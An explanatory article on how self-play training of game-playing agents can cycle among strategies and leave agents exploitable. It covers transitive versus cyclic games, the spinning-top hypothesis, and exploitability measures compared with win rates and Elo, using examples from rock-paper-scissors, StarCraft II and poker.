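# How self-play training narrows the strategies of game-playing agents and leaves them exploitable

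## Self-play, populations and the games used to study them

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against current or past copies of itself. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher next time. Programs trained largely this way have matched or beaten strong human players at backgammon, Go, chess, poker and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit self-play with strategies that surpass human expertise but warn that it may also converge on poor ones. An agent can beat its own copies for weeks and still lose to an opponent who plays in a way the copies never did.

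### From a result to a better policy

Self-play trains a policy, the rule by which the agent picks its next action from what it has observed. The policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At each step, the network gives every available action a probability, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities. AlphaStar, which DeepMind built in 2019 to play StarCraft II, is a good running example because Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe its training in detail in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

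AlphaStar gets its main reward once per game, at the end: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. By then the agent has taken thousands of actions, and a single number gives no hint which of them mattered. The usual way round this is a second learned function, the value function, which predicts the final result from the position so far. If things turn out better than predicted, the update makes the actions just taken a little more probable in similar positions. If they turn out worse, it makes them a little less probable. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, a study of a StarCraft II agent from the Chinese company Tencent, write the direction of the update as the average, over the situations and actions met in play, of

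A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. A(s, a) is how much better or worse the action did than predicted. A positive A moves the parameters in the direction of ∇ log π(a | s), and a negative A moves them the opposite way. Training consists of very many of these tiny moves.

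An agent that acts at random rarely wins, so at first it has hardly any reward to learn from. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, where simulated ant-like and human-like bodies had to race, wrestle and take penalty kicks. For roughly the first 10–15% of training, they rewarded basic skills such as standing and walking, gradually reducing this reward to zero so that only the result of the contest counted afterwards. DeepMind instead began AlphaStar's training with imitation, teaching the network to predict human players' actions from 971,000 recorded games.

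The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the agent that no longer learns, and adds it to the population from which it picks opponents. The next opponent may be the newest copy or an older one. Zhang and colleagues fit most self-play methods into one loop: train a policy against sampled opponents, add it to the population, re-evaluate the members against one another, and recalculate how often each should serve as an opponent. AlphaStar's training ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Its population was a league, meaning that the members had different training tasks, and some of them trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

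Han and colleagues point out that once the training program has picked an opponent, the learning agent can treat that opponent as part of its environment, like the terrain. Methods for training a single agent then work unchanged. However, this also limits what the agent can learn, because training reinforces whatever scores well against the opponents the program picked, and opponents it never picked have no influence on the reward.

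### Why train against copies

Human experts are scarce and play slowly. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the system's first version, reports that each agent experienced up to 200 years of StarCraft in 14 days of training, more than any panel of human opponents could have supplied. Hand-written programs play quickly, but their strategies are limited. StarCraft II comes with a computer player that has ten levels of difficulty. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the game as a training environment for researchers, judges that this player's fixed rules make its strategies narrow and easy to exploit. An agent that has learned to beat such a program has little more to learn from it.

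A copy of the agent needs only computing time to serve as an opponent, but the amount can be large. Each of the twelve agents training in AlphaStar's league played 16,000 matches at once. A copy is also exactly as good as the learner. When a beginner plays a master, the master wins whatever either of them tries, so neither can learn much from the result about which actions help. Between equal players, a small improvement affects the score. Bansal and colleagues therefore describe self-play as a "perfect curriculum", which gets harder at the same pace as the agent improves. Their simulated athletes learned to tackle, duck and fool their opponents, although they were not rewarded specifically for any of these skills.

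*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still describes self-play as extremely effective, but adds that agents may cycle through the same strategies and forget how to play well against their own earlier versions.

### Rock-paper-scissors and the terms of game theory

Most of the games in this research are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss. They differ in how much the players know. Go is a game of perfect information because the players take turns and both see the whole board and every past move. Poker is a game of imperfect information because each player's cards are hidden from the other. Rock-paper-scissors also has imperfect information because both players choose at the same time.

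It is small enough to show the remaining terms in full. Its payoff matrix gives the row player's result for every pair of choices:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Against a player who always shows rock, the best response is paper, which wins every time. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, then against a player who shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, rock earns 0 per game on average, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. Paper is still the best response, but it earns much less than the 1 per game it earns against a player who always shows rock.

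A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Then, on average, rock earns s − p, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r. These amounts add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent can be exploited. All three are zero only when r = p = s = 1/3, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose evenly at random. A player who does this breaks even on average against every opponent, even one who always plays rock, whom a best response would beat in every game.

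The same kind of table works for whole policies, with a row and a column for each member of the population and average results over many games as the entries. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, build such a table by simulation and extend it each time training produces a new policy. The table soon becomes large (900 players make about 400,000 pairs), and it cannot show how its policies would do against policies outside the population. Suppose a population contains only rock players and scissors players. Rock never loses in that table, so the table's equilibrium is to always play rock. Paper would beat this strategy in every game, but the table has no entry for paper. Lanctot and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors as their example of a game in which this kind of method has to discover every strategy before it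 reaches the true equilibrium.

### Two meanings of "meta"

Players of competitive games call the strategies that are popular at a given time "the meta", and it changes over time. For example, DeepMind notes that StarCraft players have kept finding new strategies that beat the previously popular ones. In a population of agents, the meta is the few strategies that most members currently use.

In technical papers, a meta-game is a game in which each move is the choice of a whole policy, and a meta-strategy is a set of probabilities over the policies in the population. "Opponent mixture" is a plainer name for a meta-strategy, since these probabilities determine how often the learner meets each opponent in training. Lanctot and colleagues show that several older training schemes differ only in this mixture. If all the weight is on the opponent's current policy, both sides learn at the same time.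 If it is all on the latest frozen policy, each new agent learns to beat its immediate predecessor. If it is spread evenly over all earlier policies, the scheme is called fictitious play.

A fourth choice is the Nash equilibrium of the payoff matrix. For two-player zero-sum games, a standard linear program finds the equilibrium by maximizing the mixture's worst result against any single member of the population. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) describes this calculation and still uses the term "meta-strategy" for the resulting mixture.

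The meta and the opponent mixture can differ. If 95 members of a population of 100 attack early and five play a slow defensive game, the meta is the early attack, but the opponent mixture may still have the learner play half of its games against the five defenders.

### StarCraft II in brief

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment. In the usual format, two players start at different points on a map, each with a small base and a few workers. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings and call for different strategies. Workers gather minerals and gas to construct buildings, which produce an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Most games last between a few minutes and an hour.

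Players spend the same resources on their economy and their army. Workers raise income and allow a bigger army later, while soldiers provide immediate safety or the chance to attack. The best way to divide the money depends on what the opponent is doing, but players generally see only the parts of the map where they have units, so they have to send a unit to look, which is called scouting. DeepMind compares the game to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best.

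A rush is an attack in the opening minutes, before the opponent has a developed economy or a proper defence. The attacker gives up economic growth to make it, so a failed rush can leave him well behind.

The Zergling rush is the most famous. Zerg bases produce larvae, which can turn into Zerglings, small and cheap fighters, once the player has a building called a spawning pool. One build order on Spawning Tool, a website where players share openings, starts the spawning pool 17 seconds into the game and the first six Zerglings at 1:04. The defences are well known. PC Gamer's *SC2 Week* advises Terran players to block the ramp to their base with buildings and shoot from behind them, and Protoss players to meet the attack with a few Zealots, a type of foot soldier. Even so, *PiG Daily Articles*, a series of lessons for players, warns that this very simple attack is harder to stop than it looks,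 and recommends early scouting.

In a cannon rush, a Protoss player attacks by building Photon Cannons near the enemy base. These are fixed guns that require a forge and draw power from a nearby building called a pylon. Nebu describes the steps in *Game Guide*, on Blizzard's site. The attacker sends a worker towards the enemy base right after placing the first pylon, builds the forge at home, and places another pylon close to the enemy. The attacker then adds cannons, each within range of the ones before, until they can fire on the enemy's buildings. Scouting is the key to stopping the rush, since a player who notices it late may find the base surrounded. Liquipedia's *PartinG's "Adios Amigo" Cannon Rush (vs. Zerg)* describes a version that is completely ineffective against a Zerg player who begins with a spawning pool.

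Learning agents also find such plans. In DeepMind's first AlphaStar league, which played only Protoss, agents at first favoured quick rushes with Photon Cannons or with Dark Templars, soldiers invisible to most units, but abandoned these rushes as training went on. Han and colleagues at Tencent applied AlphaStar's method to Zerg with far less computing power. In several runs, their main agent settled within a few days on either the Zergling rush or another early attack with a unit called the Roach.

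A human beginner who has lost once to a cannon rush will look out for the stray worker next time. An agent in self-play can learn the same lesson from such a loss, but only if some opponent in its population uses the strategy. If none does, the agent's win rate can climb for weeks against every opponent in training, yet it may remain as vulnerable to a cannon rush as it was at the start.

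## Strategic cycles: when beating the last opponent is not progress

An agent's rising win rate against earlier copies of itself proves improvement only in games where players can be ranked consistently. In other games, an agent can beat one predecessor after another without getting any better.

### Transitive and non-transitive games

Let φ(v, w) stand for the average result of agent v against agent w, where +1 means that v wins every game and −1 that it loses every game. In a zero-sum game, φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if each agent has a rating f, a single number, that fixes every result by subtraction:

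φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

If the result of a game is the difference between the players' ratings, and A beats B and B beats C, then A has the highest rating and must also beat C. Simply subtracting ratings is too strict for most real games, because a win rate cannot go above 100% however large the gap in skill. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore also define monotonic games, in which the result is an increasing function of the difference in ratings. The Elo system used in chess applies the same idea, giving a player rated 400 points above another a winning probability of about 91%.

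A game is non-transitive if it contains a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No rating can describe the loop, since A's rating would have to be higher than itself. In a purely cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, each agent's wins and losses cancel out, so its results average zero over all opponents.

In a transitive game, whatever helps against one opponent helps against all of them, so the choice of training opponent doesn't matter. In a monotonic game, the opponent only has to be close enough in strength to learn from, and a copy of the agent always is. But as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, self-play also assumes that an agent that beats its latest predecessor would beat all the earlier ones, and this assumption fails when strategies form a cycle.

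### Rock, paper, scissors, rock

Suppose an agent starts by always playing rock, and each training step replaces it with a best response to its latest self. The agent goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, so after 300 steps it is playing rock again. Every new agent beats its predecessor in every game, but from the third agent on, each also loses every game to the agent two steps back. Against an opponent who mixes the three moves evenly, every agent wins as often as it loses, on average.

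One might blame the jumps and expect smaller steps to settle on the even mixture. They don't. The replicator equation, the most widely used model in evolutionary game theory, lets a strategy's share of a population grow in proportion to how much more it earns than the average. Let r, p and s now be the shares of rock, paper and scissors players. Each move earns the same as it did against an opponent who mixed the three in those proportions, and the population as a whole earns zero on average. This gives

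dr/dt = r(s − p), dp/dt = p(r − s), ds/dt = s(p − r)

The three relative growth rates add up to zero, so the product r·p·s never changes. At the equilibrium, with a third of each, this product is 1/27. A population that starts with half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors has a product of 1/32, so it can never reach the equilibrium. Instead, it circles the equilibrium as paper players multiply by beating the many rock players, then scissors players multiply by beating the many paper players, and so on.

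*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) describes cycling as the normal behaviour of simple learning rules in two-player zero-sum games. Learning makes progress at first by eliminating strategies that do worse than some alternative against every opponent. The population then cycles among the surviving strategies, repeatedly returning almost exactly to where it started. When learning is simulated in discrete time steps, the population drifts away from the equilibrium. Only its average over the whole run approaches the equilibrium, which is one argument for training against past opponents as well as the latest.

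Balduzzi and colleagues use an even simpler example, the disc game. Each agent is a point (v₁, v₂) in a disc and scores v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against an agent at (w₁, w₂). The direction in which v improves fastest is then (w₂, −w₁), at right angles to the line from the centre to the opponent. Against its own copy, an agent therefore always moves sideways around the centre and never towards it, although the centre is the only point that no opponent can beat. The example is less special than it looks, since Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show that a sum of disc games can represent essentially any symmetric two-player zero-sum game, exactly or as closely as one likes. (In a symmetric game, both players have the same strategies to choose from.)

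### Splitting a game into skill and cycle

Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. An agent's rating is its average result over all agents, itself included, and the cyclic part c is whatever the ratings leave unexplained:

f(v) = average of φ(v, w) over all w

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

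In an invented example with three StarCraft plans, an early rush beats an economic opening in 95% of games (a score of +0.9), the economic opening beats an early defence in 80% (+0.6), and the early defence beats the rush in 65% (+0.3). Each plan's rating is the average of its row in the payoff matrix.

| | Rush | Economy | Defence | Rating (row average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rush** | 0 | +0.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
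| **Economy** | −0.9 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| **Defence** | +0.3 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |

Subtracting ratings gives the transitive part of each result, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

| Pairing | Result | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush against economy | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Economy against defence | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Defence against rush | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 |

The cyclic part is rock-paper-scissors with a win worth 0.6 instead of 1. The ratings predict the right winner in only one of the three pairings. Economy and defence have equal ratings, although economy wins four out of five games against defence, and the rush is rated above defence, which beats it.

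A rating of this kind also depends on which agents are in the table. If a second, identical defender is added, the rush and the economic opening are both rated +0.075 and each defender −0.075, so the rush loses its lead although no agent plays differently. With no defender, ratings of +0.45 and −0.45 fit the one remaining result exactly, and the table no longer shows the cycle that still exists in the game. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent that looks hopelessly outclassed may belong to a cycle that the population only partly contains.

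They also tried self-play in Colonel Blotto, a strongly cyclic game. In their version, each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas and wins by having more coins than the opponent in more of the areas. The final self-play agent did worse than the populations produced by three other training methods. But all the agents from the self-play run, taken together, slightly outperformed two of those populations, because the run had passed through useful strategies besides the final agent's.

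### The spinning-top argument

Self-play has worked well in Go and StarCraft, which is surprising if cycles are so easy to construct. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. It pictures the strategies of a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill.

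Czarnecki and colleagues argue that for a game to be worth playing, practice must improve results, so experienced players generally beat beginners. This gives the game a strong transitive part. People also want different styles of play, such as chess openings that do well against some replies and badly against others. Players of similar skill can therefore have lopsided records against one another, which is the cyclic part. They suppose that this variety shrinks among the strongest strategies, where results depend mostly on skill, and among the weakest, because few strategies lose to everything. They place the most variety and the longest cycles in between.

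"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that long cycles exist. In its construction for Go, each player spends the opening placing stones only on their own half of the board, in an order that encodes an identity number. Both players then consult a prearranged list of who should beat whom, and the designated loser loses on purpose. The list can contain any set of results, including a cycle in which player 2 beats player 1, player 3 beats player 2, and so on until player 1 beats the last player. Each half of the board has about 180 points, enough to encode some 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The same method can produce any list of results for 47 players in tic-tac-toe. It doesn't work in rock-paper-scissors, because the first move ends the game before the players can exchange numbers.

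Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that no sensible person would play like this. They place these strategies at middling skill because someone using them would be trying neither to win nor to lose. The proof establishes that enormous cycles exist, but the cycles' position in the spinning top and the narrowing above them are conjectures.

The last step concerns populations. Suppose a game has six strategies, novice and expert versions of rock, paper and scissors, and every expert beats every novice. An agent that trains only against its latest self and takes the smallest available improvement goes from novice rock to novice paper to novice scissors and round again. Now let the population contain all three novices, and require each new agent to beat every member. No novice can do so, so the next agent has to be an expert. (In this tiny game two novices would be enough, since no novice beats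 both rock and paper.)

Czarnecki and colleagues prove this for any game whose strategies fall into layers, with every strategy in a higher layer beating every strategy in a lower one. If the population is at least as large as the widest layer, and each new member beats all current members, training cannot cycle forever and must move up to higher layers. Moving up gets easier above the widest layer, because each layer is no larger than the one below.

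### Measuring nine games

Real games do not divide this neatly, so Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser grouping that they call Nash clustering. They compute the Nash equilibrium of a payoff matrix, put the strategies that have positive probability in it into the top cluster, remove them, and repeat on the rest. In the example above, the three experts form the top cluster and the three novices the next. A cluster's size measures how much cycling there is at that level. A higher cluster as a whole at least breaks even against a lower one, though individual members may lose.

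They applied this to Hex and Go on tiny boards, two sizes of Quoridor, tic-tac-toe, a reversed tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, and StarCraft II. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 deterministic strategies, so they sampled strategies instead of testing them all. For the board games, they used search programs that looked zero to nine moves ahead, with up to 50 random variants of each, and added programs that tried to lose, to represent the weakest play at the bottom of the spinning top. Removing duplicates left about 1,000 strategies per game. For StarCraft II, they used the payoff matrix from AlphaStar's league. All of the games showed a wide middle and narrow ends.

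They then simulated training inside these tables. A population started with the weakest strategies, and at each step the weakest available strategy that beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Choosing the weakest imitates a learner that improves in small steps. Small populations cycled in all nine games. Above a critical size, which differed between games, nearly all runs reached the strongest strategies. A population of one was enough in a game where Elo ratings determined every result, while no population size was enough in the disc game.

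### How well the premises hold up

The shape of the spinning top depends partly on which strategies are sampled. A cluster can contain only strategies that somebody put into the table, so sampling more strategies of middling skill makes the middle look wider. Czarnecki and colleagues also found the spinning top in a table of random numbers, where they drew each strategy's skill from a bell curve and added some luck to each pairing. The shape appeared because most of the strategies had middling skill. They offer this as a simple model of games of skill, but the result also means that the shape alone is weak evidence about the rules of any particular game.

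The StarCraft data are also problematic because AlphaStar's training process taught each new player to beat earlier ones, which would make the earliest players tend to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the result describes the game as AlphaStar played it, and not necessarily StarCraft II itself. The best evidence against a pure sampling effect comes from tic-tac-toe, where they calculated, without sampling players, how long a cycle their message-passing proof guarantees among players who search to a given depth. The guaranteed length fell rapidly as the search got deeper.

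Sanjaya, Wang and Yang objected in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) that all these strategies came from programs, which may play differently from people. They collected over a billion human games from two chess sites and found the same shape, with most cycles at ratings between 1300 and 1700, where most players are. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar concentration of cycles at middling ratings in human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

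However, a "strategy" in the chess study is a band of ratings, which groups together all the players at that level. Where two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that Elo predicts. Elo always favors the higher-rated band, so its predictions alone cannot form a cycle, and every cycle needs some real games. These are most plentiful between 1300 and 1700, so part of the peak may reflect the amount of data there.

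The most important premise for strong agents is that the clusters narrow towards the top, but this doesn't hold in some games. In Colonel Blotto the clusters keep growing with skill, because to avoid losing on average, a player has to choose at random among more and more arrangements of coins. Czarnecki and colleagues respond that theorists invented Blotto for study, whereas the games people enjoy unfold move by move. But they also found that Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker that unfolds move by move, seems to behave like Blotto. Both games hide information from the players, as StarCraft does, and hidden information rewards unpredictable play even among experts. The top of StarCraft may therefore not be as narrow as that of Go.

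Nor can anyone know in advance how large a population has to be. Czarnecki and colleagues note that finding the width of the widest layer would mean searching the whole game, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly. By their own theorem, Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. A cycle has to fit inside one layer, so if Go had layers, one of them would be at least that large. No population could hold so many strategies, yet AlphaStar's league succeeded with almost 900 players in a game that allows far longer cycles. The guarantee therefore cannot explain the success of real systems that start from the bottom. It can help only if training starts above the widest part. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that systems can start there by imitating human players, as AlphaStar did, or by searching ahead, as Go programs do.

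In the chess tables, where the largest clusters held about 50 rating bands, populations of 50 or more reached the top. But Sanjaya and colleagues found that the smallest sufficient population did not always match the largest cluster, even though they had the whole table. A population that covers one cluster will always find its next member higher up, but it is not guaranteed to cover the next cluster.

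### A cycle or a standstill

An agent's win rate against a current copy of itself stays near 50% whether it is improving, cycling or not changing. Researchers' wording also blurs these cases. *A-PSRO* (2023), for example, describes learning algorithms as stagnating in cyclic spaces, although an agent in a cycle may change its play constantly. To tell the cases apart, researchers can play saved checkpoints against each other and arrange the results by age in a payoff matrix.

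| | Newest against the one before | Newest against older checkpoints | Typical size of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Progress** | Wins | Wins | Grows with the difference in age |
| **Cycle** | Wins | Beats some, loses to others | Large, with no steady trend |
| **Standstill** | About even | About even since learning stopped | Close to zero |

Vinyals and colleagues ran a check of this kind in a reduced version of AlphaStar's training, with one map and only Protoss players. They recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training. With pure self-play the figure was 46%, so the agent typically won less than half its games against at least one earlier version. In the rock-paper-scissors loop the figure would be zero, so the cycling here was mild. When half of the training games were against past versions, chosen with a preference for difficult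 ones, the figure rose to 71%. Elo ratings against a separate set of test opponents showed little of this difference, at 1,519 for pure self-play and 1,540 for the mixed training.

The researchers calculated the Nash equilibrium over all players in the full league at successive points in training. It gave little weight to old players, so they concluded that learning was neither cycling nor going backwards. This is good evidence about the strategies in the league, because a cycle would have kept some old players useful. The researchers also observed that the agents kept changing which units they built, but this is weaker evidence, because agents in a cycle would do the same.

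Results can fluctuate during training even when the training is working. *PopuLoRA* (2026) compares a language model that sets reasoning problems for itself with a population of models that set problems for one another. The population did better on separate tests, even though its success rate in training went up and down while the single model's looked almost perfect.

Progress can stall because the agent has reached an equilibrium and has nothing left to gain. *DiffFP* (2025) points out that it can also stall in a perfectly transitive game, either because every small change makes the agent worse although a large one would help, or because its network cannot represent a better policy. The checkpoints' payoff matrix looks the same in all these cases. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, players who mix the three moves evenly break even with one another, and so do players who have stopped learning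 and always choose rock. A newcomer who always plays paper would beat the rock players every game but only break even with the mixers.

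## Exploitability: the worst case against the average

An agent that breaks even with its own checkpoints may have reached an equilibrium, or it may lose every game to an opponent that plays differently. Exploitability, the amount an agent loses to its worst-case opponent compared with perfect play, distinguishes these cases.

### The definition at work

The value of a two-player zero-sum game is the average result when both players follow equilibrium strategies. In rock-paper-scissors it is zero. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), which develops strategies for beating imperfect opponents, defines a policy's exploitability as what a fully rational opponent can earn against it above this value:

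exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

Here u(σ, π) is the opponent's average result when it plays policy σ against π, and v is the opponent's value of the game. The maximum is over every policy the game allows, including those no agent has ever used.

Suppose a player shows rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Against this mix, rock earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 per game on average, paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and scissors earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The best response is to play paper every time, so the mix has an exploitability of 0.3. A player who shows each move equally often has an exploitability of 0, and one who always shows the same move has the maximum, 1. Against a population with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, all of these players break even on average.

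Many games favour one side. In 3x3 Dark Hex, a small board game in which the players cannot see each other's pieces, the first player can force a win. A second player who loses every game there still has an exploitability of zero, because perfect play would lose too. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, therefore average over the two roles:

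exploitability(π) = [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)] / 2

J is the first player's average result, π₁ and π₂ are the agent's policies in the two roles, and π₁′ and π₂′ are the opponent's. The value of the game cancels out, so exploitability can be calculated without knowing it. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, which also hides the pieces, the value for the first player is about 0.67. Suppose the best opponent averages 0.70 when the agent moves second and can hold the agent to 0.50 when the agent moves first. The agent gives up 0.03 in one role and 0.17 in the other, an average of 0.10, which matches the formula's result of (0.70 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.10.

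Other measures combine the roles differently. NashConv, a common measure, adds the two losses, which gives 0.20 here. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses the larger loss, 0.17, and notes that exploitability traditionally applies only to two-player zero-sum games. Figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even for the same game.

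### What a low exploitability guarantees

If an agent has zero exploitability and plays each role half the time, no opponent can beat it on average. Rudolph and colleagues add that in complex games, even agents with low but nonzero exploitability tend to win reliably in practice.

An agent that is hard to exploit does not necessarily win by much, as the even mix in rock-paper-scissors shows. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give a less extreme example from Leduc poker, a miniature poker game. They matched a near-equilibrium strategy against a weak agent trained by reinforcement learning. The near-equilibrium strategy won 0.72 per game, about 30% of the 2.39 that a best response would have won. A match result can also understate the loser's weakness. The weak agent lost only 0.72 per game to the near-equilibrium strategy, but it was slightly more exploitable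 than a player who acts at random.

Exploitability can also fail to distinguish between agents of very different strength. Timbers and colleagues point out that in a game such as chess, an agent that loses to a single brilliant line of play and an agent that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find a winning line, which would separate the two.

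### Average win rate and Elo

Suppose one agent wins every game against nine of ten test opponents and loses every game to the tenth, while a second agent wins 60% of its games against each of the ten. The first agent has the better average, 90% to 60%. But an opponent who knows how the first agent plays can play like the tenth test opponent and beat it every time.

An average also depends on who the opponents are. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' particular flaws but are themselves exploitable. If all the test opponents favour rock, an agent that always plays paper will score well. AlphaStar's matches against people on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, measured this kind of average. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the match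 conditions did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar was when the same opponent could play it repeatedly.

Elo ratings adjust for the strength of the opponents, but they still summarise results in one number per agent. The system predicts that A beats B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(A) − f(B))))

where f is the rating and α is a constant that sets the scale. After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was a surprise. Now let A always beat B, B always beat C and C always beat A, with every pair playing equally often. Each agent wins half of its games, which is exactly what equal ratings predict, so the ratings settle at the same number. The three agents look interchangeable and average, although each of them loses every game to one of the others and is therefore as exploitable as an agent can be.

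Even this tie depends on how often each pair of players meets. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that Elo ratings still have a single resting point in non-transitive games, but that this point changes with the schedule. If A and B play each other twice as often as either plays C, A's rating on the usual chess scale works out to about 73 points above C's, and C's to about 73 above B's, even though C beats A every time.

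Elo can mispredict results even without a cycle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52% and A beats C in 90%. The first two results correspond to rating gaps of about 35 and 14 points, which together predict that A beats C only 57% of the time, so no set of ratings can fit all three results. A high Elo rating is good evidence that an agent wins often against opponents like those it has met, at about the same frequencies, but it puts no limit on how badly the agent does against any one of them.

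### Exact calculation in small games

Once an agent's policy is frozen, finding the best response to it is a single-player problem. The calculation works backwards from the end of the game. At each information state, a set of situations that the player cannot tell apart, the responder weights the hidden possibilities by how likely the frozen policy and chance make them, then picks the action with the highest average result. The answer is exact, but the calculation has to cover the whole game.

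Timbers and colleagues report that computing exploitability exactly takes 30 microseconds for Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. They call it barely feasible for two-player limit Texas Hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points. It is infeasible for the no-limit version, which has about 10^160.

Researchers who train neural networks have therefore mostly reported exact exploitability for tiny games. The largest game in Rudolph and colleagues' survey of earlier work is a version of Liar's Dice with 24,576 information states. In 2025 they released a program that computes exact exploitability for five games with about 6 to 27 million information states each, usually in 30 to 90 seconds. It represents each policy about a thousand times more compactly than the full game tree and generates payoffs as needed instead of storing them.

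The increase matters because small games test a different skill from large ones. In Leduc poker, an agent keeps meeting the same few situations and has to learn nearly exact probabilities for each. Rudolph and colleagues argue that in a large game, an agent has to play well in a vast number of situations it never visited in training. A low exact exploitability in Leduc poker proves that the agent has no serious weakness there, but the method that trained it may do much worse in StarCraft.

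Exploitability also depends on which game it is calculated in. Poker programs often simplify the game by grouping similar hands and playing every hand in a group identically. A strategy can be perfect in the simplified game and still be exploitable in the full one, because an opponent can take advantage of the grouping. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) therefore finds its strategies in the simplified game but calculates the best response in the full one.

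### A freshly trained opponent in large games

Where exact calculation is impossible, researchers can freeze the agent and train a new opponent whose only task is to beat it. The new opponent's winnings, less the value of the game, estimate the agent's exploitability. Since a best response would win at least as much, the estimate is a lower bound:

result of the trained opponent ≤ result of a best response

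A high exploitability estimate proves that the agent has a weakness, because the trained opponent exploits it. But a low estimate can mean either that the agent is strong or that the search for an opponent was poor.

To measure a frozen agent's exploitability, Timbers and colleagues trained a neural-network opponent by combining reinforcement learning with a search that looks ahead using the agent's own policy. In small games, where they could compute the exact exploitability, the opponent found between 86% and 97% of it. In a version of no-limit Texas Hold'em with four betting options, they tested the method on very simple policies. It found all of the exploitability of a player who always folds and 99% for a random player, but only 69% for a player who always calls. An older poker-specific method, which assumes that opponents call, found 99% for the constant caller but only 65% for the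 random player. Either method alone would have greatly understated the exploitability of one of these weak players.

In their chess experiment, the trained opponent learned to beat a copy of the agent saved after 50,000 training steps, but none saved after 100,000 or more. The researchers attribute this failure to the opponent never winning a game at first, which left it no reward to learn from. However, the final agent could not beat Stockfish, an existing chess program, set above strength level 5, so better opponents very probably existed and the training did not find them. The same method did find a way to win in Go.

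A failed attempt is ambiguous, and it also takes a lot of computation. The large runs used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day, and even in Leduc poker the trained opponent took five million times as long as the exact calculation.

More recent papers have tried to make the estimate more reliable:

- *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three opponents with different methods and keeps the best result, so that one method's failure does not decide the matter.
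- *NashDreamer* (2026) trains ten opponents from different random starting points and also keeps the best. It adds a useful check: an opponent that scores less than the agent scores against itself has not finished learning, since copying the agent would have done better.
- *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of takeover auctions, first tests its trained opponent on smaller auctions in which the exact answer is known, and then applies it to one that is too large to solve.

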